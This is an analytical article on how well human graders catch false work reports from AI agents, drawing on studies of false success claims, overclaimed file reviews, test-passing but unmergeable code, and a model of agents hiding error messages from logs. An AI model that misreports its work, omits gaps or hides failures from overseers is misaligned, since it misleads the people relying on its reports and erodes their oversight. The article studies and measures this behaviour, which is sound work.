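# How Accurately Human Supervisors Grade an AI Agent's Report of Its Own Work

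## The report, the grade and the truth

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks of several steps. When it finishes, it usually leaves a work report, which is its own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. A person, called the grader, then accepts or rejects that account, and is sometimes wrong. Researchers measure how often graders are wrong by comparing their verdicts with a ground truth, which is a check of the outcome that doesn't rely on the agent's report or the grader's opinion. Few studies make this comparison directly, and they are small.

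In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface through which a person directs and reviews an agent that operates a browser. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online shopping cart. One participant, P5, added garlic puffs and fries to the order. P5 believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed two. A live view of the browser was available in a panel next to the text.

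For an episode like this, a study has to record what the agent claimed (three items), what the grader decided (to believe it) and what was true (two items). If the researchers had kept only the decision and the state of the cart, they would know that P5 ended up with the wrong order, but not that a false statement led to it. If they had kept only the claim and the state of the cart, they would know that the agent's report was false, but not whether the grader believed it. Outside the laboratory, the most common gap is the truth, since a review system may store only "approved". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that such a system's record of acceptances and rejections is, on its own, no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad, because a carefully approved item looks the same in it as a rubber-stamped one.

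The log that misled P5 consisted of descriptions of the agent's actions, so it counts as a claim even though it is called a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes claims from other records by who produces them. A coding agent writes its plan and its closing report, while the software around it records each tool call as it happens, without the agent's involvement. In the real coding sessions the paper examined, the closing report referred to only about one action in eleven, by a count that relied partly on a language model to match statements to actions. Even a report with no false sentences therefore covers only some of the agent's actions, and a grader who reads nothing else judges only those.

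### Grading a result and grading a report

Whether an agent's answer is right is a separate question from whether the agent did what it says it did, and a grader can get one right and the other wrong. As Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or describe successful work inaccurately.

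Agents often report their failures truthfully. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by the wording of the agent's last message. In 753 of them (44%), the agent acknowledged that it could not complete the task or transferred the customer. In 616 (36%), it falsely claimed success, such as a refund with no trace in the database. The remaining 361 did not clearly fit either category. Someone who accepts one of the 753 honest reports as true is correct even though the task failed, but a study that scores only the task's result cannot record that judgment.

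The reverse case, where the work is done but the report of it is wrong, looks more trivial, but it occurs in real work. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10.

Some cases fall between these two. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted errors in collections of files and gave the files to agents to review. They define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript contradicts, whether or not the delivered work is good. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it found 517 of the 1,237 planted errors and missed 720. A grader who spot-checked those findings would see real errors, correctly described, and might well trust the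 claim of a complete review too.

In most studies with human graders, researchers ask the first question, about the result. In a later part of their work, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people a finished run and asked, "Is this result correct?" In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning code that passed the visible checks but violated a requirement. Participants left 43 of 71 defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. These ratings apply to the code, and the researchers did not ask participants to judge what the agent had told them about its work.

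How far such findings apply to reports depends on what the report contains. If it contains only the claim that the task is done, the report is true exactly when the result is right, so grading the result also grades the report. Most reports contain other claims, such as which tests ran, how many files the agent read, or why the earlier version failed, and grading the result doesn't test those.

### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

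Once a study has the claim, the decision and the truth, each graded report falls into one of four cells.

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader accepts it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The grader rejects it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

P5's belief in the three items was a false acceptance. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of false reports that graders accept, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of true reports that they reject. In a study of results, the same rates apply to wrong and right answers. The *base rate* is the share of all reports that are false. It describes the agent and its tasks, while the two error rates describe the grader.

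A false acceptance rate of 40% means that graders accepted 40 of every 100 false reports. The share of accepted reports that are false is easy to confuse with this rate, but it also depends on the base rate.

Papers also name these errors differently. Many call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, because they treat acceptance as the positive verdict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat rejection as the positive verdict, so their "false alarm" is a correct recommendation that the overseer rejected. Research on AI advice uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the user switches to that advice, counting only cases in which the user's first answer differed from it. This measure excludes cases in which the user had already made the same error, so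 it cannot be used as a false acceptance rate.

Many papers give one figure, overall accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right. It merges the two kinds of error and weights them by whatever mixture of true and false items the experimenters happened to choose. With one of the displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried, a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants were right 57% of the time. Behind that middling number were 92% correct verdicts on right answers and 39% on wrong ones. The test contained two wrong answers for every right one. Had nine answers in ten been right, and had participants judged each kind exactly as well as before, their accuracy would have come out at about 86%, without anybody having become better at noticing a mistake. (Twelve people and three tasks are too few to say much about flowcharts, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.)

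Overseers can also reject too much good work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, language models acting as overseers caught nearly every planted error, but the most suspicious of them rejected at least 58% of the correct recommendations. This is only indirect evidence about people. An accuracy score cannot show whether such an overseer is poor at telling good work from bad (discrimination) or merely reluctant to accept anything (acceptance threshold).

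### A worked example

In an invented example, a grader reviews 100 reports, 30 of which are false, and accepts 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The grader therefore accepts 75 reports, 63 true and 12 false. Grading has cut the share of false reports from 30% of all reports to 16% of accepted ones, but it has also rejected seven true reports.

In general, with *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate, the share of accepted reports that are false is

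*ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

Here that is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16.

Suppose the agent starts writing more persuasively. The work behind the reports stays the same, and the grader accepts true reports at the same rate, but the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60%. The grader now accepts 18 false reports, 50% more than before, along with the 63 true ones. Of these 81 accepted reports, 22% are false.

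It may be more realistic to assume that a persuasive style also helps true reports. Suppose it helps them so much that the grader accepts all 70. The grader then accepts 88 reports, of which 18 (20%) are false. Yet the grader's accuracy rises from 81 correct verdicts in 100 to 82, because it accepts seven more true reports and only six more false ones, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would record a slight improvement.

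The original 81% is just as ambiguous. A much stricter grader, who rejected all 30 false reports and accepted only 51 of the 70 true ones, would also reach 81 right verdicts, but would send 19 true reports back to be checked again. Which grader is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing an error in a payment system is much worse than needlessly rechecking a restaurant list.

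The invented base rate of 30% is plausible. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports by coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim, false or unsupported by the records, in 37% of them. This standard is demanding, since a single wrong count is enough to include an otherwise accurate report in that 37%. But base rates vary widely between agents, even on the same tasks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran a capable agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks, and 64 of its 331 claims of success (19%) were false. For a weaker agent on the same tasks, the share was 55%. If the grader in the first example, who accepts 90% of true reports and 40% of false ones, handled both agents' success claims, just under 10% of the accepted claims would be false for the capable agent and about 35% for the weaker one. Without the base rate, a user can therefore learn little from an experiment's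 error rate about how far to trust an accepted report.

### Why the grade matters

People act on the verdict. A customer who believes a report of a refund stops asking for it, and a developer who accepts "done" merges the code or moves on to other work. As Yang and colleagues note, a later agent may resume the task from the accepted report, so one false acceptance can affect work that nobody connects with it. Grades can also serve as a training signal. If graders prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits a gap, training on their verdicts rewards the claim and penalises the admission. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible cause of overclaiming, though they did not test it. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because the graders used in training had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

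## How studies establish the truth, and how often reports are false

Researchers have several ways to establish the ground truth for an agent's report, and each leaves something unchecked.

### Ways of checking without the report

The most direct way to check a report is to inspect what the agent left behind. In the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, a program compares the final state of the environment, such as an airline's bookings, with the state that a correct solution would have produced, so the agent's wording can't affect the result. But the comparison doesn't show how the agent reached that state. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, which found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks or invented communications, in between 27% and 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had scored as successes. If the final state is correct but the report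 describes a check that never took place, a grader is right to reject the report, yet a study that relied on the final state alone would record a false rejection.

The final state also doesn't show what the agent claimed, so Advani identified claims using two lists of phrases, one for claims of completion ("has been", "all set") and one for admissions and handovers ("unable to process"). A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 92 of the 100 labels of false success. The lists can still mislabel a run. Suppose an agent issues a refund correctly but forgets the exchange that the customer also wanted. Its closing sentence about the refund is true, but the sentence matches the first list and the task counts as failed, so the run is labeled a false success. Wording isn't a problem in AppWorld, a second benchmark in the same paper, because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field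 when they finish.

For code, researchers usually run hidden tests, which the agent hasn't seen, on the program it delivers. These tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gives a small example in its August 2025 *Research Update*, which compares tests with human review. An agent wrote a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The agent's version returned the array, the human programmer's version returned nothing, and none of the tests covered the difference. The instructions didn't make clear which was right. Tests can also reject a valid solution because it differs from what their writer expected.

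Experts can judge what tests leave out, such as whether code is readable. A study could let a panel of them examine each piece of work without a time limit and treat their joint verdict as the truth. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes fairly close. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, though only one maintainer judged each change. Expert verdicts are still opinions. These maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Experts also can't tell from a finished piece of work which files the agent opened along the way.

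For their file reviews, Smyth and colleagues used tool logs to determine which files the agents had touched. They searched the tools' output for lines of text that occur in only one file, and counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared. They then gave a language model the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and had it classify whether the report claimed a complete reading, admitted the gap or did not mention it.

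This standard is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. A log also shows only that a text reached the agent, not what the agent made of it. In a side experiment, the researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The log would have supported its claim to have read the file, but its report restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. These reports also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without any.

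Planting errors lets researchers know in advance what a careful reader should find. Smyth and colleagues hid between one and four defects in each folder, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Before the main runs, they confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they had repaired the defect. The method does not measure errors that nobody planted, so a report that mentions every planted defect may still be wrong about the rest of the folder. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes agents make on their own. The validation also kept only defects that a model can find when shown the relevant files.

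Having another language model read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded could save the work of building these checks. Advani tested five such judges with several kinds of prompt and measured them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. On tau2-bench the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.58. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent never had, raised its score only to 0.63.

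The judges also had to score false successes against honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a good judge would have scored them alike. Instead AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges consistently rated runs with confident closing language as more successful. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it does show that a study can't safely use a language model's overall impression of a run as its ground truth. The model judge in the file-review study had a narrower job, since a program had already determined which files the agent had missed. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, though this doesn't show that they were correct.

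### What the checks find

The 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench are part of a collection of 9,876 runs by eight models. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47–48% of the failed retail runs, and only 3% of the failed telecom runs (15 runs). A grader doesn't know which runs failed, and so faces a different rate, the share of success reports that are false. If every successful run ended with a report of success, that share was about 12% in the airline and retail tasks and about 0.4% in telecom.

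The 19% that Kumar and colleagues found for their capable desktop agent and the 55% they found for the weaker one, an open model called UI-TARS-1.5-7B, are shares of this kind. The capable agent made 64 false claims in 71 failed runs. It never declared failure in roughly 9,100 calls, though it had a command for doing so. In one failed run, it noted in its reasoning that it had been going in circles, then reported the task as done.

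The file-review study produced higher rates. The agent left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. In 409 of them the agent claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. In one run with an explicit claim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In one with an omission, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Whether such a report counts as false depends on whether the standard is the literal truth of its sentences or the impression they leave. The share of all reviews in the study with a false report was 36% if only explicit false claims count, and 55% if omissions count too.

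A grader who believes a false claim of complete review risks overlooking many defects. Agents that made such a claim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. The misses depended largely on what the agents had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but anyone who read their reports knew that part of the folder was unchecked.

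The next table compares the published figures with the share of false reports a grader would see. The tau2-bench entries in the last column are based on the assumption that every successful run reported success.

| Study and setting | Published figure | What a grader would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | 45–48% of failures | about 12% of success claims false |
| Advani, telecom | 3% of failures | about 0.4% of success claims false |
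| Advani, AppWorld | 76% of failures with a stated outcome | about 71% of success claims false |
| Kumar and colleagues, capable agent | 90% of failures | 19% of success claims false |
| Kumar and colleagues, weaker agent | 44.9% of success claims correct | 55% of success claims false |
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 80% of incomplete reviews | 55% of all reviews misleading |

The last column gives base rates. The AppWorld row comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and only from the two agent designs that ever reported failure. Agents of the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, whether or not they had done the task, so their reports carried no information.

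### Why the rates differ so much

The base rate of false success claims depends on how often the agent fails and how often it claims success when it has failed, and one can rise while the other falls. The weaker desktop agent solved 32.1% of its tasks, or about 116 of 361. If it claimed success on all of those, and 44.9% of its success claims were correct, it made about 142 false claims across 245 failures. It therefore claimed success in at most 58% of its failures, compared with 90% for the capable agent. The weaker agent was, if anything, less inclined to misreport a failure, but its claims were much less reliable because it failed so often.

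Models also differ on the same tasks. On tau2-bench, the share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read that model's reasoning and found arguments for why the action should have worked instead of checks of the database. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 8 of 100 runs but left a gap unmentioned in 54. Claude Sonnet 5 showed nearly the reverse pattern, with 48 explicit overclaims and 14 omissions. A grader who has learned to distrust claims of completeness would do better with Claude Sonnet 5 than with Grok-4.6.

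The task matters as well. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, so if an agent announces a repair that didn't work, the customer might soon say so. This may explain the 3%, but Advani offers it only as a hypothesis, because there is only one such domain and it differs from the others in other ways too.

Task difficulty has a less obvious effect on false reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. In AppWorld, however, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. These findings are compatible because false claims can make up a smaller share of failures while failures become more common. On easy AppWorld tasks, agents that failed but claimed success had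 usually stopped early, averaging 23 calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

Changing how an agent is set up can also lower the base rate of misleading reports while a published percentage rises. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either forbade agents to delegate or required them to hand parts of the review to subagents, agents that the main one directs. With delegation, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 reviews (46% to about 31%), so a grader would have met fewer of them. The number of incomplete reviews fell proportionally more, from 342 to 195, so the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, which could be misread as delegation making reports worse.

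None of these figures is an estimate for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made their folders larger and more complex because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they did most of this tuning with Claude Opus as the agent. Many reports from developers' real sessions are also unfaithful, even though nobody designed those sessions to provoke false claims.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

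So far the reports have been judged against checks that were assumed to be correct. For code, METR has compared the check itself with a stricter standard. In its *Research Update*, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR then ran tests that the agent couldn't see, which the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all the tests for a task in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

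METR staff then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, asking whether the project could accept the whole change without substantial extra work. To pass, a change needed correct core functionality, adequate tests of its own, documentation, tidy formatting, and no other serious quality problems. None of the 15 passed.

Only four changes had passed the hidden tests, and these matter most for the question of ground truth. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality despite passing the hidden tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four acceptable. One of them, a function that cuts text without splitting emoji, did exactly the same job as the human version but still needed about 15 minutes of work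 on everything around the code.

Four changes by one model from early 2025 can't establish a rate. Even if reviewers would accept 40% of test-passing changes, they would reject all four about one time in eight. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and mature projects like these have stricter rules than most software projects.

The follow-up with four maintainers removes some of these doubts. METR used 95 of the 500 real open-source problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and tested five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Roughly half would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' rejections of good human work. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

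The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. For one problem, they judged that valid work had failed. This evidence suggests that tests pass unacceptable work more often than they fail acceptable work, though 27 problems is a small sample. The maintainers did not have access to the automatic checks that a project normally runs on each change, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would.

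How well tests work as ground truth for grading depends on the claim being graded. Tests can largely settle whether a function now handles emoji, but not whether a change is ready to merge. If a grader rejects a report that a change is ready to merge because it breaks something elsewhere, the grader is right, but a study that treats the tests as ground truth would count the rejection as an error.

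### How wrong labels distort an error rate

When the ground truth mislabels a result as right or wrong, the study counts the grader's verdict on it in the wrong column of its table. The invented grader from earlier has a false acceptance rate of 40% and accepts 90% of right results. Given 1,000 results, 300 of them wrong, this grader accepts 120 wrong results and 630 right ones.

The researchers don't know which results are wrong, so they rely on hidden tests. Suppose the tests fail 200 of the 300 wrong results and 50 of the 700 right ones, so the study labels 250 results wrong. If these are no easier or harder to grade than other wrong and right results, the grader accepts 80 of the 200 that are really wrong and 45 of the 50 that are really right. The study then reports a false acceptance rate of 50% (125 of 250) instead of 40% (80 of 200), because it counts the 45 correct acceptances as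 errors.

Faulty tests can also make the rate at which the grader accepts wrong results look too low. Errors that tests miss are likely to be subtle, so people may miss them too. Suppose the tests fail no right results but pass 100 of the 300 wrong ones, and these 100 are the hardest to recognise. The grader accepts 80 of them and 40 of the other 200, so the true rate is 120 out of 300, or 40%. But the study counts only the 200 that failed the tests as wrong, so it reports 20% and records the other 80 acceptances as correct. If the tests also failed 50 right results and the grader accepted 45 of them, the study would report 85 acceptances among 250 results labelled wrong. That is 34%, which is close to the true rate only by luck.

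For the general case, let *m* be the share of results labelled wrong that are really right, *c* the grader's acceptance rate for the wrong results that the check catches, and *r* the false rejection rate. Provided the grader treats mislabelled right results like other right ones, the measured false acceptance rate is

(1 − *m*)*c* + *m*(1 − *r*).

Most graders accept most right results, so the second term grows quickly with *m*, and *m* rises as agents improve. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 results are wrong, and the tests catch all of them but also fail 40 of the 950 right results, or about 4%. The study then labels 90 results wrong, and the grader accepts 56 of them, 20 that are wrong and 36 that are right. The study reports a false acceptance rate of 62%, although the grader's real rate is 40%.

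Researchers can correct part of this with little work by re-examining every result that the grader accepted and the check rejected, since there are usually few of them. In this last example there are 56, and a careful second look would clear 36. Subtle errors that both the grader and the tests missed are harder to find, because they are mixed in with correct results. To estimate their number, researchers would have to sample the results that both accepted and examine the sample by some other method.

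## What theory predicts about graders' errors

A false acceptance rate doesn't show why graders accepted false reports, even when the reports are correctly labeled as true or false. The graders may have been unable to tell false reports from true ones, they may have decided that looking harder wasn't worth the time, or they may have seen the same evidence for both. Each explanation is backed by a body of theory and has a testable implication.

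### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. Applied to grading, the theory assumes that every report gives the grader some impression that it is true. True reports give stronger impressions on average, but some false reports look convincing and some true ones look doubtful. The grader accepts a report when the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the acceptance threshold.

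Let *H* be the share of true reports that the grader accepts and *F* the false acceptance rate. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. The first quantity, d-prime, measures discrimination, as the distance between the averages of the two curves. A grader who can't tell true from false has a d-prime of 0. The second, the criterion, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that the grader accepts readily. (In the paper by Chen and colleagues, a negative value means the opposite.)

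The table applies the formulas to the invented grader from the earlier examples, before and after the agent's reports become more persuasive.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Only false acceptances rise | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Both acceptance rates rise | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

In the second row, the grader has become worse at telling true reports from false ones. In the third, discrimination has hardly changed, but the grader accepts more reports, both true and false. The false acceptance rate is 60% in both rows, so that rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting *F* from *H* doesn't solve the problem, because the difference falls from 0.50 to 0.36 in the third row, which looks like a loss of discrimination. Researchers therefore have to include true reports in the test and publish both *H* and *F*.

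Training that makes people more sceptical may not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from studies in which people judged news headlines. After playing Bad News, an online game that teaches common tricks of misinformation, people rated false headlines as less reliable, and researchers took this as a sign that the game worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham later reanalysed the data with separate measures of discrimination and threshold. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports a repeat of one of the exceptions, an Indian study in which everybody saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. The repeat used 150 people and varied which set came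 first. Neither discrimination nor the threshold changed detectably. Any training for graders also needs to be tested with separate measures of discrimination and threshold.

A change in *c* doesn't show that the grader has adopted a new standard. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that either the threshold or the perceived evidence may have moved. A polished style that makes every report look somewhat more convincing gives the same figures as a grader who has become less strict. In the second row of the table, *c* also falls, but a grader with a fixed standard could produce that row because the false reports have become more convincing, which moves the midpoint from which *c* is measured.

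The assumption of equal width matters too. False reports may vary more than true ones, from absurd to flawless. If their impressions were spread one and a half times as widely, a grader who only relaxed the threshold until *F* reached 0.60 would accept 98% of true reports, and the formula would show d-prime rising from 1.5 to 1.8. In small studies, chance alone can change d-prime by this much. Because *z*(1) is infinite, researchers commonly add half a case to the number of acceptances and one to the number of reports. With this correction, accepting all ten of ten true reports instead of nine raises d-prime by about 0.6, more than the drop between the first two rows.

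A lenient threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. If a false acceptance does *L* times as much harm as a false rejection, and *b* is again the base rate, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

*c* = ln[*bL* / (1 − *b*)] / *d′*.

For the original grader, with 30% of reports false and both errors equally harmful, this gives a threshold of −0.55, almost exactly the one the grader already has. If false acceptances were ten times as harmful, the grader should accept only 43% of true reports and 4% of false ones. If the agent improved until only 10% of its reports were false, and both errors were again equally harmful, a grader just as able to tell true reports from false ones should accept 99% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. Signal detection theory predicts that false acceptance rates rise as false reports become rarer, even when graders are no worse at recognising them.

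According to signal detection theory, a persuasive report could reduce a grader's d-prime or move the grader's threshold. Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities on language models that audited restaurant recommendations. The account attached to a recommendation ranged from nothing to a long list of checks, including a claim to have re-examined the very requirement that a wrong recommendation violated. Longer accounts didn't make the models miss more errors, but they made some models stricter, which is the opposite of the shift people usually fear. The most suspicious model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. However, these models were always shown the customer review that exposed each error, whereas a person who grades an agent's report often has to find the evidence.

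### How much checking is worth the time

Finding evidence takes time, and the first minutes usually achieve the most. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, builds a model on this. It concerns drafts written by AI, but it applies equally to reports with a false claim somewhere in them. If a report contains an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with an average of *κ* minutes. A grader who checks for *V* minutes therefore finds it with probability

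1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*).

If a grader takes five minutes on average to find a given error, they will find 63% of errors in the first five minutes of checking, another 23% in the next five, and only 9% in the five after that.

An error that the grader finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that slips through costs *M* minutes later, often somebody else's. The grader should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute in expectation. At a base rate of *b*, this happens after

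*V* = *κ* ln(*b* / *b*₀) minutes, where *b*₀ = *κ* / (*M* − *R*).

Below the break-even rate *b*₀, errors are too rare for checking to be worthwhile. In Lijo's example, repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing one wastes 600, so *b*₀ is about 0.85%. The false acceptance rates in the next table follow from the same formulas.

| Reports that are false | Minutes of checking | False reports accepted | Reports both false and accepted |
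|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 28% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

When the agent makes a tenth as many errors, the grader spends 11.5 fewer minutes on each report and accepts ten times as large a share of the false ones, so about as many errors get through as before. A grader who accepts a large share of a reliable agent's false reports may therefore be acting sensibly and correctly estimating how often the agent errs.

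Graders' errors also depend on how much of the loss from a missed error falls on the grader. If a missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes but the grader bears only 60 of them, the break-even rate rises to 10%. With 30% of reports false, the grader then checks for five and a half minutes and accepts a third of the false reports, instead of 2.8%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rational workers with no psychological bias can reduce oversight more than their institution would want. In that model, a tiny difference in the ability to verify can also lead to very different behaviour. Participants in an experiment usually have even less at stake than employees, so their error rates may overstate those of employees.

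Graders can also misjudge how often the agent's reports are false. Suppose 30% are false, but a persuasive style leads the grader to believe that only 3% are. The grader checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and accepts 28% of the false reports instead of 2.8%. By Lijo's formula, this grader appears to save about 12 minutes per report, but counting the additional missed errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A grader who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but for any curve of detection over time, a grader who believes errors are rarer checks for no longer than before, and usually for less time.

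Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs with nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. It was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. When the prompt truthfully gave a higher error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average, but 96% of reviews checked either nothing or everything, whereas the theoretical model predicts a gradual increase. When the prompt put the error rate at 3% and it was really 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when the prompt gave the true rate, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none under the true rate.

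The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the false statement about reliability caused harm by making the reviewer check less. But the reviewer's prompt stated the costs, so it may simply have been following instructions, and nobody gives human graders a list of costs like that. The human evidence that Lijo cites is indirect and ambiguous. In a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 84.5% of those who worked without AI got a difficult task right, taking 38 minutes on average, compared with 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, who took 26 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or may have had too little at stake to check it.

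The model also leaves out false rejections, because its grader never mistakes a sound report for a faulty one. If researchers tell graders that false reports are rare, the threshold account predicts no change in d-prime, but this model predicts that graders will check less and gather less evidence, so d-prime should fall along with the time they spend. To distinguish the two, a study has to record what graders opened and for how long, as well as their verdicts.

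### When the grader sees only part of what happened

Extra time doesn't help a grader who has no access to the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an agent on such a grader's judgments. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and training makes the agent more likely to behave as it did in the runs they preferred.

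In this model, a run is a sequence of states of the world, and each run has a true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. The apparent value of a run is its expected value under that belief. Training on the evaluator's comparisons of runs as if the evaluator had seen everything favours the behaviour with the highest average apparent value, whatever its true value.

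If the apparent value of a run exceeds its true value, the difference is the overestimation error, and if it falls short, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference behaviour, normally the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's behaviour has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher average apparent value.
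- *Overjustification*: the agent's behaviour has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but also a lower average true value.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure brings the total to −5. If the installation succeeds half the time, installing openly is worth an average of (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 points, and installing with errors hidden is worth (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.

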